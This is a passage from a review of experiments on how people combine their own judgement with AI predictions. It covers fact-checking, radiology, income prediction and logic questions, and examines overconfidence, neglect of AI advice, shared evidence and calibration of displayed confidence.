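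2. They estimated how s depended on the truth, on the AI's hidden prediction and on effort, and used this to predict the spread of s in the blocks where people did see the AI.
3. They matched information to answers by rank. Among statements with the same AI prediction, they assumed that the answer a fifth of the way up the ranking came from the information a fifth of the way up. This shows what people answered for each combination of s and x.
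4. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the truth from s and x, and compared people's answers with it.

People gave their own information far more weight than the Bayesian benchmark did (c = 1.6 in the weighted formula) and the AI's prediction only slightly less (b = 0.8). Someone with these weights would answer 34% in the example above. Correcting the weight on the AI's prediction would raise that only to 41%, while correcting the weight on their own information would raise it to just over 50%, enough to change the answer to "true".

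Across the whole set of statements, overconfidence also lowers accuracy more than distrust of the AI does. Removing overconfidence from the estimated rule would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing distrust of the AI, which Agarwal and colleagues call AI neglect, would raise it by 0.1 points. Fully Bayesian judgement would raise it by 2.2 points.

The researchers calculated these gains without training anyone to be less confident, and they had not preregistered this part of the analysis. The method also assumes that everyone combines information in the same way. Because it measures people's information through their slider answers, careless answers would look like overconfidence. Someone who drags the slider to zero without much thought gives an extreme answer on weak evidence, whatever they believe about their own ability. Still, the gap between 1.7 and 0.1 is wide, and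 careless answers wouldn't explain why people responded to the AI almost as much as they should have.

### Less effort when the AI is confident

People in the first group also did less research when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the prediction was 100% than when it was 50%. In the second group, showing the predictions cut the average time per statement from 48 to 45 seconds, and the share of statements for which people said they had consulted outside sources from 69% to 63%.

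It is sometimes sensible to search less, since there is little to gain from checking a statement that a calibrated AI rates as 98% likely to be true. But it does harm if people then disagree with the AI because of a hasty search. The evidence for such harm is modest. When the AI's prediction was below 25%, showing it to people made their own information 2.7 points less accurate (standard error 1.3). Across all statements, the loss was only 0.1 points, which could easily be due to chance.

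How much a confident prediction reduces people's effort matters for design. If people stopped working whenever they saw one, it could be better to make the predictions less precise or withhold them. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a more precise AI reduced recruiters' effort by nearly 40%, and the recruiters made better decisions with the less precise one. In the fact-checking data, though, the benefit of an exact prediction outweighed the lost effort at every level of AI confidence.

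### When to automate and when to show the prediction

The researchers used the first group's results to work out which decisions to give to the AI and which to leave to people. They then tested five arrangements on the second group, and each person worked under all five in random order. The table also includes the AI alone for comparison. The times are averages over all statements, including those that no person saw.

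| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide and see the prediction | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide and see one of three broad predictions | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | none |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without seeing its prediction | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
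| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its prediction | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

In the best arrangement, the AI decided whenever its prediction was below 33% or above 69%. This beat the AI alone by 1.6 points and people with the AI's advice by 2.6 points (p < 0.001 for both), so it achieved complementarity, which advice alone did not. It did so by not letting people decide the statements on which they would have wrongly overruled the AI.

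Showing people the prediction on the remaining statements raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be chance. Those predictions were all fairly close to 50%, so they gave people little information. If a person must make every decision, however, the prediction is worth showing, because it raised accuracy by about 3.5 points. Showing it as one of three broad levels worked as well as giving the exact figure.

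The best statistical combination of people's answers and the AI's reached 75.3%, hardly more than the simple division of labour. But these people had seen the AI's predictions, so their answers already contained some of its influence. Answers given independently might have added more.

Another possible remedy is to exaggerate the AI's confidence, which at first would work equally well on overconfident and distrustful people. An AI could report 100% whenever its real estimate was 75% or more. The researchers calculated that accuracy would rise to 74.7% if people took the exaggerated figures at face value. Once people learned to discount them, it would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for unexaggerated figures.

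People have less to add when the AI is more accurate. Agarwal and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's predictions with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements. With web search, Sol was right 86.4% of the time, and 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. The best arrangement would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but its advantage over the AI alone would shrink from 2.3 points to 0.4. People who saw Sol's predictions and made every decision themselves would score 83.0%, more than three points below Sol alone. That assumes people would respond to a given probability from Sol as participants did to the same probability from GPT-4o in 2024.

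### Radiologists who underweight the AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied professionals and reached a different conclusion in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The 227 radiologists in their experiment read chest X-rays with and without the AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Martin later reanalysed the data from this experiment. The AI had learned from 224,316 X-rays but didn't use clinical histories. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity and cardiomediastinal abnormality, and measures error as the distance between a radiologist's stated probability and the verdict of five specialists.

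The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking patients by how likely they were to have a finding. Seeing its predictions narrowed the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but did not reduce their average error. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced that error by 4%, so the radiologists could use extra information when it came in a familiar form.

Radiologists' average accuracy didn't change with the AI because gains in some cases offset losses in others. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and less accurate when its prediction was in the middle of the range. Distrust of the AI can't explain the losses, because someone who adjusts their estimate too little in the right direction still gets closer to the right answer. Reduced effort probably doesn't explain them either, since radiologists took about 4%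 longer with the AI.

The best explanation is that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although both had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose a finding occurs in 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%. The AI, having detected the same shadow and nothing else, also gives 30%. The probability should stay at 30%, but if the radiologist treats the AI's figure as separate evidence, the radiologist counts the shadow twice and arrives at 62%. Consistent with this, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised radiologists' probabilities on average, whereas a Bayesian with the same information would have lowered theirs.

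The radiology team estimated the two errors together, using data from radiologists who had read the same patient with and without the AI. The estimated weights were 0.26 on the AI and 0.88 on the radiologist's own judgement. A model in which radiologists ignored the overlap fitted the data clearly better than models in which they allowed for it. In 22.5% of readings, ignoring the overlap should have pushed the radiologist in the wrong direction. Seeing the AI increased the average error in those readings by 0.042, compared with an overall average error of 0.22.

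The two errors partly offset each other. In the shadow example, a radiologist who counted the evidence twice but gave the AI a weight of only 0.26 would answer 38%, which is much closer than 62% to the correct 30%. Persuading this radiologist to trust the AI more, without also teaching them about the overlap, would make the answer worse.

The practical advice nevertheless resembles that from the fact-checking experiment. The team calculated who should read which X-rays, and the best plan assigned nearly all of them either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it. Even if missing a finding were extremely harmful, radiologists would handle only about half the cases.

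### Why the two diagnoses differ

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. Moehring, who co-wrote both papers, told Krass (*Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, 2025) that radiologists learn from experience how much to trust their own reading of an X-ray. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it, and the studies differ in several other ways.

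One difference is how the two papers define neglect. In the radiology paper, people neglect the AI if they give it less weight than their own judgement. By that standard the fact-checkers neglected it too, since they gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own judgement 1.6. In the fact-checking paper, the comparison is with the weight a Bayesian would give the AI, and 0.8 is not far from that. Under a common definition the groups would still differ, because the radiologists' weight of 0.26 is low by either standard, but the difference would be one of degree.

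The papers also measure people's own information differently. The fact-checking analysis first corrects people's stated probabilities for overconfidence, while the main radiology analysis uses radiologists' unaided answers as stated. A radiologist who was too sure of a diagnosis alone, and equally sure after seeing the AI, would therefore appear to weigh their own judgement correctly. The radiology team reports that its results hold when it recalibrates the radiologists' answers first, so this difference in method is less likely to explain the whole difference in findings.

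Participants' knowledge of the AI may matter more. The fact-checkers had heard that their AI's probabilities were calibrated, and they could compare its prediction with the correct answer after every statement. The radiologists read about their AI's development and past accuracy and saw its output for fifty example patients. If they were still unsure how good it was, giving its predictions little weight may have been reasonable caution. The radiology paper leaves open whether its participants reasoned badly or reasoned well from mistaken beliefs about the AI.

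The fact-checkers also shared less evidence with the AI than the radiologists did. They could search the web and GPT-4o could not, and their unaided answers were only weakly correlated with the AI's predictions (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones). Treating their own answers and the AI's predictions as independent was nearly correct for fact-checkers but a serious mistake for radiologists. An experiment with professional fact-checkers, or with amateurs who had no feedback, would help to show which of these differences matters.

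### When shared evidence makes advice harmful

Whether an AI helps at all can depend on how much its information overlaps with the person's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person and an AI that each have some of the available clues about an unknown quantity. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate their own information and the AI's are, but treats the two as independent.

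Accuracy in the model is precision, the inverse of the variance of a source's errors. Write τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knows at the start, τH for the person's and τA for the AI's. The average squared errors are then:

- person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τH)
- AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τA)
- person with the AI: 1 / T + 2λτA / T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA

The second term in the last line is the penalty for overlap. When λ is below one half, the AI helps the person, however weak the AI is. When λ is above one half, the AI helps only if τA exceeds (τ₀ + τH)(2λ − 1), so a weak AI does harm. When λ is above 1/2 + τH / (2(τ₀ + τH)), the person with the AI can never beat both the person alone and the AI alone.

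If τ₀ and τH are both 1, that upper limit is three quarters. The next table uses an overlap of two thirds and shows the lowest error among the first three options in bold. The last column shows how well a person would do if they allowed for the overlap.

| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, ignoring overlap | Person with AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **0.500** | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
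| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | **0.481** | 0.455 |
| 1.25 | 0.500 | **0.444** | 0.465 | 0.432 |

As the AI improves, the best choice changes from the person alone to the pair and then to the AI alone. If the person allows for the overlap, though, the pair is best throughout. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation will eventually be the best choice if AI systems improve and people don't get better at using them. But their model leaves out overconfidence and distrust of the AI, and the radiologists' distrust would reduce the double counting. The model is more useful for explaining how good advice can do harm than for predicting when a particular hospital should automate.

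Amin and colleagues also suggest training AI systems to predict what people tend to miss, which could reduce the overlap without making the systems less accurate. Moehring proposed something similar in the interview with Krass, and also suggested training people to combine probabilities.

### What opposite errors can guarantee

Even a perfect reasoner has trouble using an AI's forecasts without knowing how accurate they are. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when such a person can be sure of benefiting from the forecasts. The paper assumes that the person knows how their own forecasts relate to the truth and to the AI's forecasts, but not how the AI's forecasts relate to the truth.

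The AI's forecasts are guaranteed to help a person improve their own if they have at least some minimum positive association with the truth and the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, so that the AI tends to be too low when the person is too high. The person should then adjust their forecast by a small fraction of the surprise, which is the difference between the AI's forecast and what it usually gives in such cases. For example, if someone forecasts 10, and the AI usually gives 8 in such cases but this time gives 12, the surprise is 4, and the person should raise their forecast by a small fraction of 4. The size of that fraction depends on the weakest association between the AI's forecasts and the truth that the person considers possible.

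With positively correlated errors, a guarantee requires

γ < δ · Var(H | θ) / Var(H)

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth, θ, and the fraction is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts, H, that is noise rather than a response to θ. If the person and the AI share more errors, the AI has to be better, or the person worse, for the person to use it safely. A skilled person who shares many errors with an AI of unknown quality has no safe way to use it, which makes the low weight that radiologists gave their AI's predictions seem less unreasonable.

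Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments. The first figure should be treated with caution, because two forecasters who both answer 60% to a yes-or-no question will be wrong by the same amount whatever happens, even if they reasoned independently. The human forecasts in that comparison also had an average squared error of 0.51, while answering 50% every time would give 0.25, so the data may be unusual in some other way.

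Byun and Wilder tried several prompts to make the AI's errors less like people's. Only one combination of prompt and data made the two sets of errors negatively correlated. Asking for contrarian reasoning about the survey experiments changed the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. Human forecasts alone could achieve a squared error of 0.00524 at best. Adding the contrarian forecasts reduced it to 0.00490, while adding forecasts from the ordinary prompt reduced it only to 0.00510. Yet the ordinary forecasts were more accurate on their own, with a squared error of 0.0285 compared with 0.0351 for the contrarian ones.

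## Predicting incomes: correcting self-confidence, and borrowing the AI's

Agarwal and colleagues calculated how much fact-checkers would gain from losing their overconfidence, but did not try to reduce it. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to correct people's self-confidence on a simpler task, predicting from a short profile whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. But in *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same task and found that when people work with an AI that displays its confidence, their confidence in their own answers moves towards the AI's.

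### Recording confidence before the advice

Each profile listed eight facts, including age, education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours. Participants in the study by Ma and colleagues predicted the income bracket and rated their confidence on a slider from 50% to 100%. They then saw the AI's prediction, usually with its confidence, and gave a final answer. This sequence shows which answers people changed and how confident they had been in them.

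To study single answers, the researchers divided confidence into high and low and sorted each answer into one of four groups:

| Confidence | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | Match | Mismatch (overconfident) |
| Low | Mismatch (underconfident) | Match |

When the person and the AI disagree, a mismatch could lead the person to keep a wrong answer or give up a right one. In a first study with 94 people, final answers were wrong more often after a mismatch.

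The table is a crude guide to calibration, though. A perfectly calibrated person who is 60% confident in each of ten answers will get about six right, and the table counts those as underconfident. So a mismatch doesn't prove that someone misjudged their chances. Having few mismatches is closer to good discrimination than to good calibration.

To measure calibration itself, Ma and colleagues grouped each person's answers by stated confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

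ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Across people, larger errors correlated with both under-reliance (0.40) and over-reliance (0.34). But the study's measure of over-reliance counts every wrong final answer on questions the AI got wrong, even if the person was already wrong before seeing the advice. Its measure of under-reliance has the same problem. Someone who is bad at predicting incomes and doesn't know it would score badly on all three measures, however well they used the AI.

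### Three ways to correct confidence

Ma and colleagues next compared three remedies among 241 people who worked without an AI. One group had to think of the opposite before stating their confidence, by naming features of the profile that favoured the other answer and giving the most likely reason they might be wrong. Another group could bet up to ten coins on each prediction, worth a dollar per 200. The feedback group first made 20 practice predictions. After each one they saw the correct answer and whether they had been overconfident, underconfident or neither, and at the end they saw a chart comparing their confidence with their accuracy. A control group had no remedy.

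| Remedy | Calibration error | Accuracy without AI | Reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking of the opposite | Lower | Higher | Not tested |
| Betting | No clear change | Higher | Not tested |
| Feedback | Lower | Higher | Less under-reliance, no clear change in over-reliance |

The entries on reliance come from a later study, which tested only feedback. Thinking of the opposite worked about as well as feedback, but people found it more complex and mentally demanding.

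Ma and colleagues suggest that betting may not have improved calibration because people didn't care enough about losing coins. The bets were also a poor way to measure confidence. A correct prediction won the amount staked and a wrong one lost it, so anyone more than 50% confident would earn the most on average by staking all ten coins. At 60% confidence, for example, a ten-coin bet gains two coins on average and a five-coin bet gains one. People therefore had no financial reason to bet less at 60% confidence than at 90%.

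All three remedies raised accuracy, which makes the improvement in calibration harder to interpret. If someone is 80% confident and right 65% of the time, raising their accuracy to 75% shrinks the gap from 15 points to 5 without any change in confidence. The practice session may have taught people about incomes as well as about themselves. The profiles date from the 1990s, when $50,000 was a much higher income than today, and seeing 20 correct answers could have helped people adjust for that. A group that saw the correct answers without any information about their confidence would have separated the two effects.

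People were also poor judges of whether they needed help. The control group had the worst calibration, yet rated their confidence as more appropriate than did those who had feedback or thought of the opposite. (The tutorial in the next section addresses inflated ratings of overall performance, a related problem.)

### Calibrated people working with an AI

In the last study, 57 people had the feedback session and 60 did not. Both groups then predicted 20 incomes with an AI that displayed its confidence. The feedback group had lower calibration error and more accurate final answers. When people in that group disagreed with the AI, they more often chose the answer with the higher confidence, whether it was their own or the AI's.

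Most of the improvement seems to have come before people saw the AI's advice. The feedback group was right 78% of the time on its own, compared with 75% for the AI, and seeing the advice produced no statistically significant further gain. The feedback group also did not do significantly better than the other group on the questions where people initially disagreed with the AI, which are the most direct test of whether calibration helps people choose between two answers. The drop in under-reliance could have come from people getting more answers right by themselves.

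Feedback reduced errors when the AI's confidence matched its correctness, and increased them when it did not. The 20 questions show how both could happen with a well-calibrated AI:

| AI's confidence | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High (90% on average) | 9 | 1 |
| Low (60% on average) | 6 | 4 |

A calibrated person who is 75% confident in every answer and goes with the more confident party would follow the AI on the ten high-confidence questions, where it is right nine times, and keep their own answer on the other ten. Since there are only two possible answers, the person is right whenever they disagree with an AI that is wrong. If their errors are independent of the AI's, they will disagree on about three of the four questions it got wrong, where keeping their answer helps, and on one or two of the six it got right, where it hurts. Keeping their answer therefore helps on average,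 but it still means rejecting some correct advice.

Ma and colleagues recommend checking an AI's calibration before calibrating its users. This is sensible but would not have prevented these losses, because the AI was already calibrated on these questions. Its confidence mismatched its correctness on seven of the 20 questions because 60% confidence leaves a lot of uncertainty about any single answer. To have fewer mismatches, the AI would have had to be better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

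### How people's confidence moves towards the AI's

Comparing the person's confidence with the AI's is useful only if the two are separate evidence. Li and colleagues tested whether the two confidences stay separate. Their 270 participants predicted 40 incomes alone, 40 with an AI, then 40 alone. In the middle stage, the AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80.4%. People working alone were right about 64% of the time.

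The AI worked with people in one of three ways:

- As an adviser, it gave its prediction and confidence, and the person made the final decision.
- As a peer, it also gave a prediction and confidence, and the computer chose whichever answer came with more confidence.
- As a supervised decision-maker, it made every decision while the person watched.

In all three arrangements, people gave their answer and confidence on each question before seeing the AI's. They could not have copied its confidence on that question, so any influence had to come from earlier ones.

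Li and colleagues measured the distance between each person's average confidence and the AI's. It shrank by 0.42 standard deviations when people began working with the AI, and was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start after the AI was gone. The researchers found no reliable difference between the three arrangements, so even watching an AI decide appears to be enough to bring people's confidence closer to the AI's.

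Half the participants learned after every question whether they had been right. This feedback weakened the drift:

| Reduction in distance from the AI's confidence | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| From working alone to working with the AI | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| From working alone before to working alone after | 0.41 | 0.18 (could be chance) |

A likely reason is that people who see how often they are wrong have better evidence about themselves than the AI's confidence provides. Without feedback, the AI's confidence may be the only standard they have. Earlier experiments found that when two people share their confidence, their confidence levels become more alike, but here only the person's could change.

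No group went through the three stages without seeing an AI's confidence, so the experiment can't rule out every other explanation. Most people started out less confident than the AI, and anything that made them more confident over time, such as familiarity with the task, would have brought them closer to it. The stages also used different questions, which the researchers had not matched for difficulty. Two findings count against familiarity as the explanation. Accuracy stayed the same across the stages, and some people who had been more confident than the AI became less so. The second finding is weaker evidence because people who report unusually high confidence at first tend to report confidence closer to the average later.

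For most participants, moving towards the AI's level of confidence made their self-confidence less accurate. In the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but still less confident than the AI, so a further rise widened the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards it helped them. The other 44 were underconfident and could also benefit from becoming more confident, as long as they did not go too far. Before the AI appeared, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). The correlation was 0.06 with the AI and 0.03 afterwards, though all three correlations are small and part of the fall may be chance.

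The same drift could help if the AI were more cautious. In the experiment on cancerous cells described earlier, novices became better calibrated after practising with an AI that understated its certainty. Li and colleagues likewise suggest giving overconfident people an AI that shows lower confidence.

People's confidence in their final answers moved even closer to the AI's. Among those with an AI adviser, the average gap was 7.9 points for first answers and 3.0 for final ones. The closer match on final answers is less worrying, because someone who adopts a calibrated AI's answer has good reason to adopt its confidence too. The danger is that people carry that confidence over to answers the AI had no part in.

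### Why borrowed confidence defeats the more-confident rule

Suppose a person answers 100 questions. They know the subject of 50 of them well and get 90% of those right. On the other 50 they are nearly guessing and get 60% right. An AI gets 80% right on each set and always states 80% confidence. A computer uses the answer from whichever of the two is more confident, or picks one at random if they are equally confident.

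| Person's confidence on the two sets | Whose answer the rule uses | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% (their own) | The person's on the first set, the AI's on the second | 85 |
| 80% and 80% (the AI's) | Either, by coin toss | 77.5 |
| 82% and 82% (slightly above the AI's) | The person's on everything | 75 |

The person is equally good at the task in all three rows. But once they adopt the AI's confidence, their confidence no longer shows which questions they know well, and the pair does worse than the AI alone. The person in the second row is in the same position as Anna earlier. Even an algorithm that learned their true accuracy could only choose the AI every time and score 80.

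A partial drift does less damage. If 90% and 60% became 85% and 70%, the rule would still choose correctly, although a small error in either number would matter more. Li and colleagues analysed average confidence, so their main result does not show whether people's confidence became flatter or simply rose. If it rose, a rule that compares the two numbers would still let the less accurate party decide too often. In the extreme case where the comparison is unrelated to who is right and each party decides half the questions, participants who were right 64% of the time and an AI that was right 80% of the time would average 72%.

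The results fit this account. In the group where the computer made the final decision by the more-confident rule, people with worse calibration tended to have lower joint accuracy (a correlation of −0.43). The correlation was weaker among people who made the final decision themselves (−0.22). Neither correlation proves that poor calibration lowered joint accuracy, since people who are worse at the task tend to have both larger calibration errors and lower joint accuracy.

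A computer that routes decisions by comparing a person's confidence with the AI's can hide each score from the other party, so that people can't borrow the AI's confidence. A later section describes this kind of routing in practice.

### Displaying confidence in other tasks

Both teams studied lay people predicting incomes from a table of facts. Their AI systems were a logistic regression and a random forest, simple statistical models that displayed a percentage and could not discuss the case. The participants had little reason to think they knew anything the model didn't take into account. A doctor with years of feedback might be less likely to change how certain they feel, and a chatbot that sounds confident might influence people more than a number does. Experiments with other tasks support parts of the income results, but few measure whether confidence drifts over time.

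What an AI displays can affect people's confidence from one decision to the next. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people were about a quarter of a point surer of their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI displayed high rather than low certainty. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an AI's answer raised people's accuracy from 37% to 50%. Also seeing an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

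The confidence an AI displays can also change how often people take its advice without improving their decisions. In Ma and colleagues' first study, showing the AI's confidence reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes similar results from earlier work. In one experiment, hedged answers made people less likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. In another, people followed confident advice more often but gained nothing, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. However, confidence does not always affect behaviour. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that confidence was a poor predictor of when people switched answers in a question-answering game, and that explanations citing specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

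A misleading confidence display does clear harm. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), three of whom later worked on *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. They kept the AI's accuracy at 70% and varied only its average displayed confidence.

| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy |
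|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points |

Only about a quarter of the people whose AI was overconfident or underconfident noticed this. In a second experiment, people were told about the problem and given feedback. About three quarters then recognised it, but they also lost trust in the AI's predictions, and their final results did not improve significantly. This is a problem for the idea of giving overconfident people a cautious AI, because they might become better calibrated but would also ignore more good advice.

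Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found the same split between matches and mismatches as Ma and colleagues. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and AI advice that was right half the time. The advice raised accuracy by 20 points when the AI was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but by only 2 points when it was confident and wrong or unsure and right. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from which puzzles were in each set.

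An AI's confidence can be hard to use even when it is perfectly calibrated. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn at random, and could revise their guess after seeing an AI's probability that it was red. The AI was calibrated, but the experimenters chose which cards to reveal. For one group, they tended to hide red cards when the pile was redder than the AI's probability suggested, and to reveal extra red cards when it was less red. Among piles with the same AI probability, seeing more red cards could therefore mean that red was less likely.

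Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez use "alignment" to mean the fit between a player's confidence and the AI's, which is different from people's confidence drifting towards the AI's. Players whose first guess was the worse one ended up with the better one at least 15 percentage points more often in the groups with good fit. But those groups also saw different cards. A cleaner comparison kept the cards the same and adjusted the AI's probabilities to suit the players' confidence. This improved final guesses by about 2 points, and the evidence was much stronger among players whose first guess had been the better one.

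### When a less accurate AI helps more

A person who has to decide when to follow an AI needs its confidence to separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the person is right 55% of the time. If one AI is right 66% of the time but equally confident in every answer, the person does best by always following it, and scores 66%. Another AI is right only 55% of the time, but its confidence is high whenever it is right and low whenever it is wrong. Out of 100 questions, the person can take this AI's answer on the 55 where its confidence is high and answer the other 45 themselves, getting about 25 of those right, for a total score of almost 80%.

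Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, turned this idea into a formula. They measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence is useless for telling them apart, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The formula uses a related quantity, d, which is the distance between the average confidence of right and wrong answers, in standard deviations on the logit scale. If θ is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's, the best achievable accuracy is

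h · [θ · Φ(r) + (1 − θ) · Φ(r + d)] + θ · [1 − Φ(r)]

where r = (logit h − logit θ) / d − d / 2, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. The first part covers questions where the AI is too unsure to follow and the person uses their own answer. The second covers those where the person follows the AI and it is right. The formula assumes that the person knows their own accuracy and what the AI's confidence means.

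Li and Steyvers then tested the idea on 110 people, who watched moving dots and said which of four colours was most common. They then saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could change their own answer. The table compares their results with the formula's predictions for someone who is right 55% of the time, which was the participants' average before advice.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | Formula | People with the AI |
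|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

The AI that was right 55% of the time helped people more than three AI systems that were right 66% of the time. People also came fairly close to the best possible result, which is unusual among the experiments so far. The conditions were favourable, because people completed 100 trials and saw the correct answer after each one, so they could learn how far to trust the AI's confidence. Each AI had only 21 to 23 users, and the experimenters generated its confidence artificially.

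Developers may seldom have to choose so starkly between accuracy and discrimination. Li and Steyvers examined 102 versions of older open language models on a reading test, and the more accurate ones usually discriminated better too (a correlation of 0.84). The finding is most useful for choosing between models of similar accuracy, because benchmark scores alone would not show which one discriminates better.

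The same reasoning applies to people. In simulated pairs built from image-classification data, *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making* found that joint accuracy rose about as much when the person's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones as when the AI's did. But people may not be very good at this. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, participants' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones only slightly, whether their advice came from an AI or from other people.

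## Reasoning questions: how AI help changes people's view of their own performance

The income experiments measured how sure people were of single answers. People can also misjudge how many questions they got right in total, and this may affect whether they take advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied this problem with 249 people answering logic questions. It found that people who overrated their scores relied too little on an AI, and it tried to correct this by showing people their mistakes.

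### Overrated scores and rejected advice

Each question had a short passage and four possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They did this for six questions, then four, then another six. The experimenters chose the AI's answers so that four in each set of six were right. After each set of six, participants estimated how many of their final answers were right.

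On the first six questions, 101 people overestimated their score. The table compares them with everyone else.

| | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Accepted correct advice after a wrong first answer | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 67% | 41% | 27% |

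People who overestimated their scores accepted correct advice less than half as often as people who estimated them accurately. They were no better at resisting wrong advice, but the AI was wrong on only two questions in the set, so the last row is based on very few answers per person.

These differences are probably overstated, because He and colleagues sorted people by the same final answers they used to measure reliance. Suppose two people both start with three right answers and believe they finished with four. One accepts correct advice on two questions, finishes with five and is counted as underestimating themselves. The other rejects the same advice, finishes with three and is counted as overestimating themselves. They rate themselves equally and are in different groups only because of how they used the advice. Caplin and colleagues avoided this problem in the age experiment and still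 found that overconfident people wasted good advice, which makes the direction of the result believable, though not its size.

### The Dunning–Kruger effect

He and colleagues were looking for the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overrate themselves the most. Kruger and Dunning described it in 1999 after testing people on humour, grammar and logic. As Koch (2026) summarises in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, low performers greatly overestimated their standing relative to others, while high performers slightly underestimated theirs. Kruger and Dunning argued that this happens because people need the same skills to recognise a good answer as to produce one. In He and colleagues' study, 73% of the 63 lowest scorers on the first six questions overestimated their score, compared with 11% of the 63 highest scorers.

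Arithmetic explains part of this pattern, as in the age experiment. If everyone gave the same estimate regardless of their real score, low scorers would overrate themselves and high scorers would underrate themselves, even though neither group would know more about its own performance than the other. Luck exaggerates the pattern because some people are in the bottom group after bad luck.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues outline the dispute over the Dunning-Kruger effect in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024). Gignac and Zajenkowski argued in 2020 that the effect may be a statistical artefact, while Jansen and colleagues reproduced it in 2021 in a sample of thousands. A large sample confirms that low scorers overrate themselves, but it can't by itself show why. To support Kruger and Dunning's explanation, researchers have to show that low scorers have less insight into their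 performance than other people.

### Showing people their mistakes

Half of He and colleagues' participants received a tutorial on the four questions between the two sets. They saw the correct answer to each question and, if they had chosen wrongly, an explanation of why their choice was wrong and the correct answer was right. The other half answered the same four questions without feedback.

He and colleagues then looked at the 87 people in the tutorial groups who had misjudged their score on the first set. After the tutorial, their estimates were off by an average of 1.14 questions, down from 1.67. The tutorial's effect on how they used the AI depended on whether they had overestimated or underestimated their score.

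| | Had underestimated (37 people) | Had overestimated (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 73% → 55% | 46% → 51% |
| Accepted correct advice after a wrong first answer | 68% → 45% | 24% → 36% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 72% → 30% | 29% → 52% |

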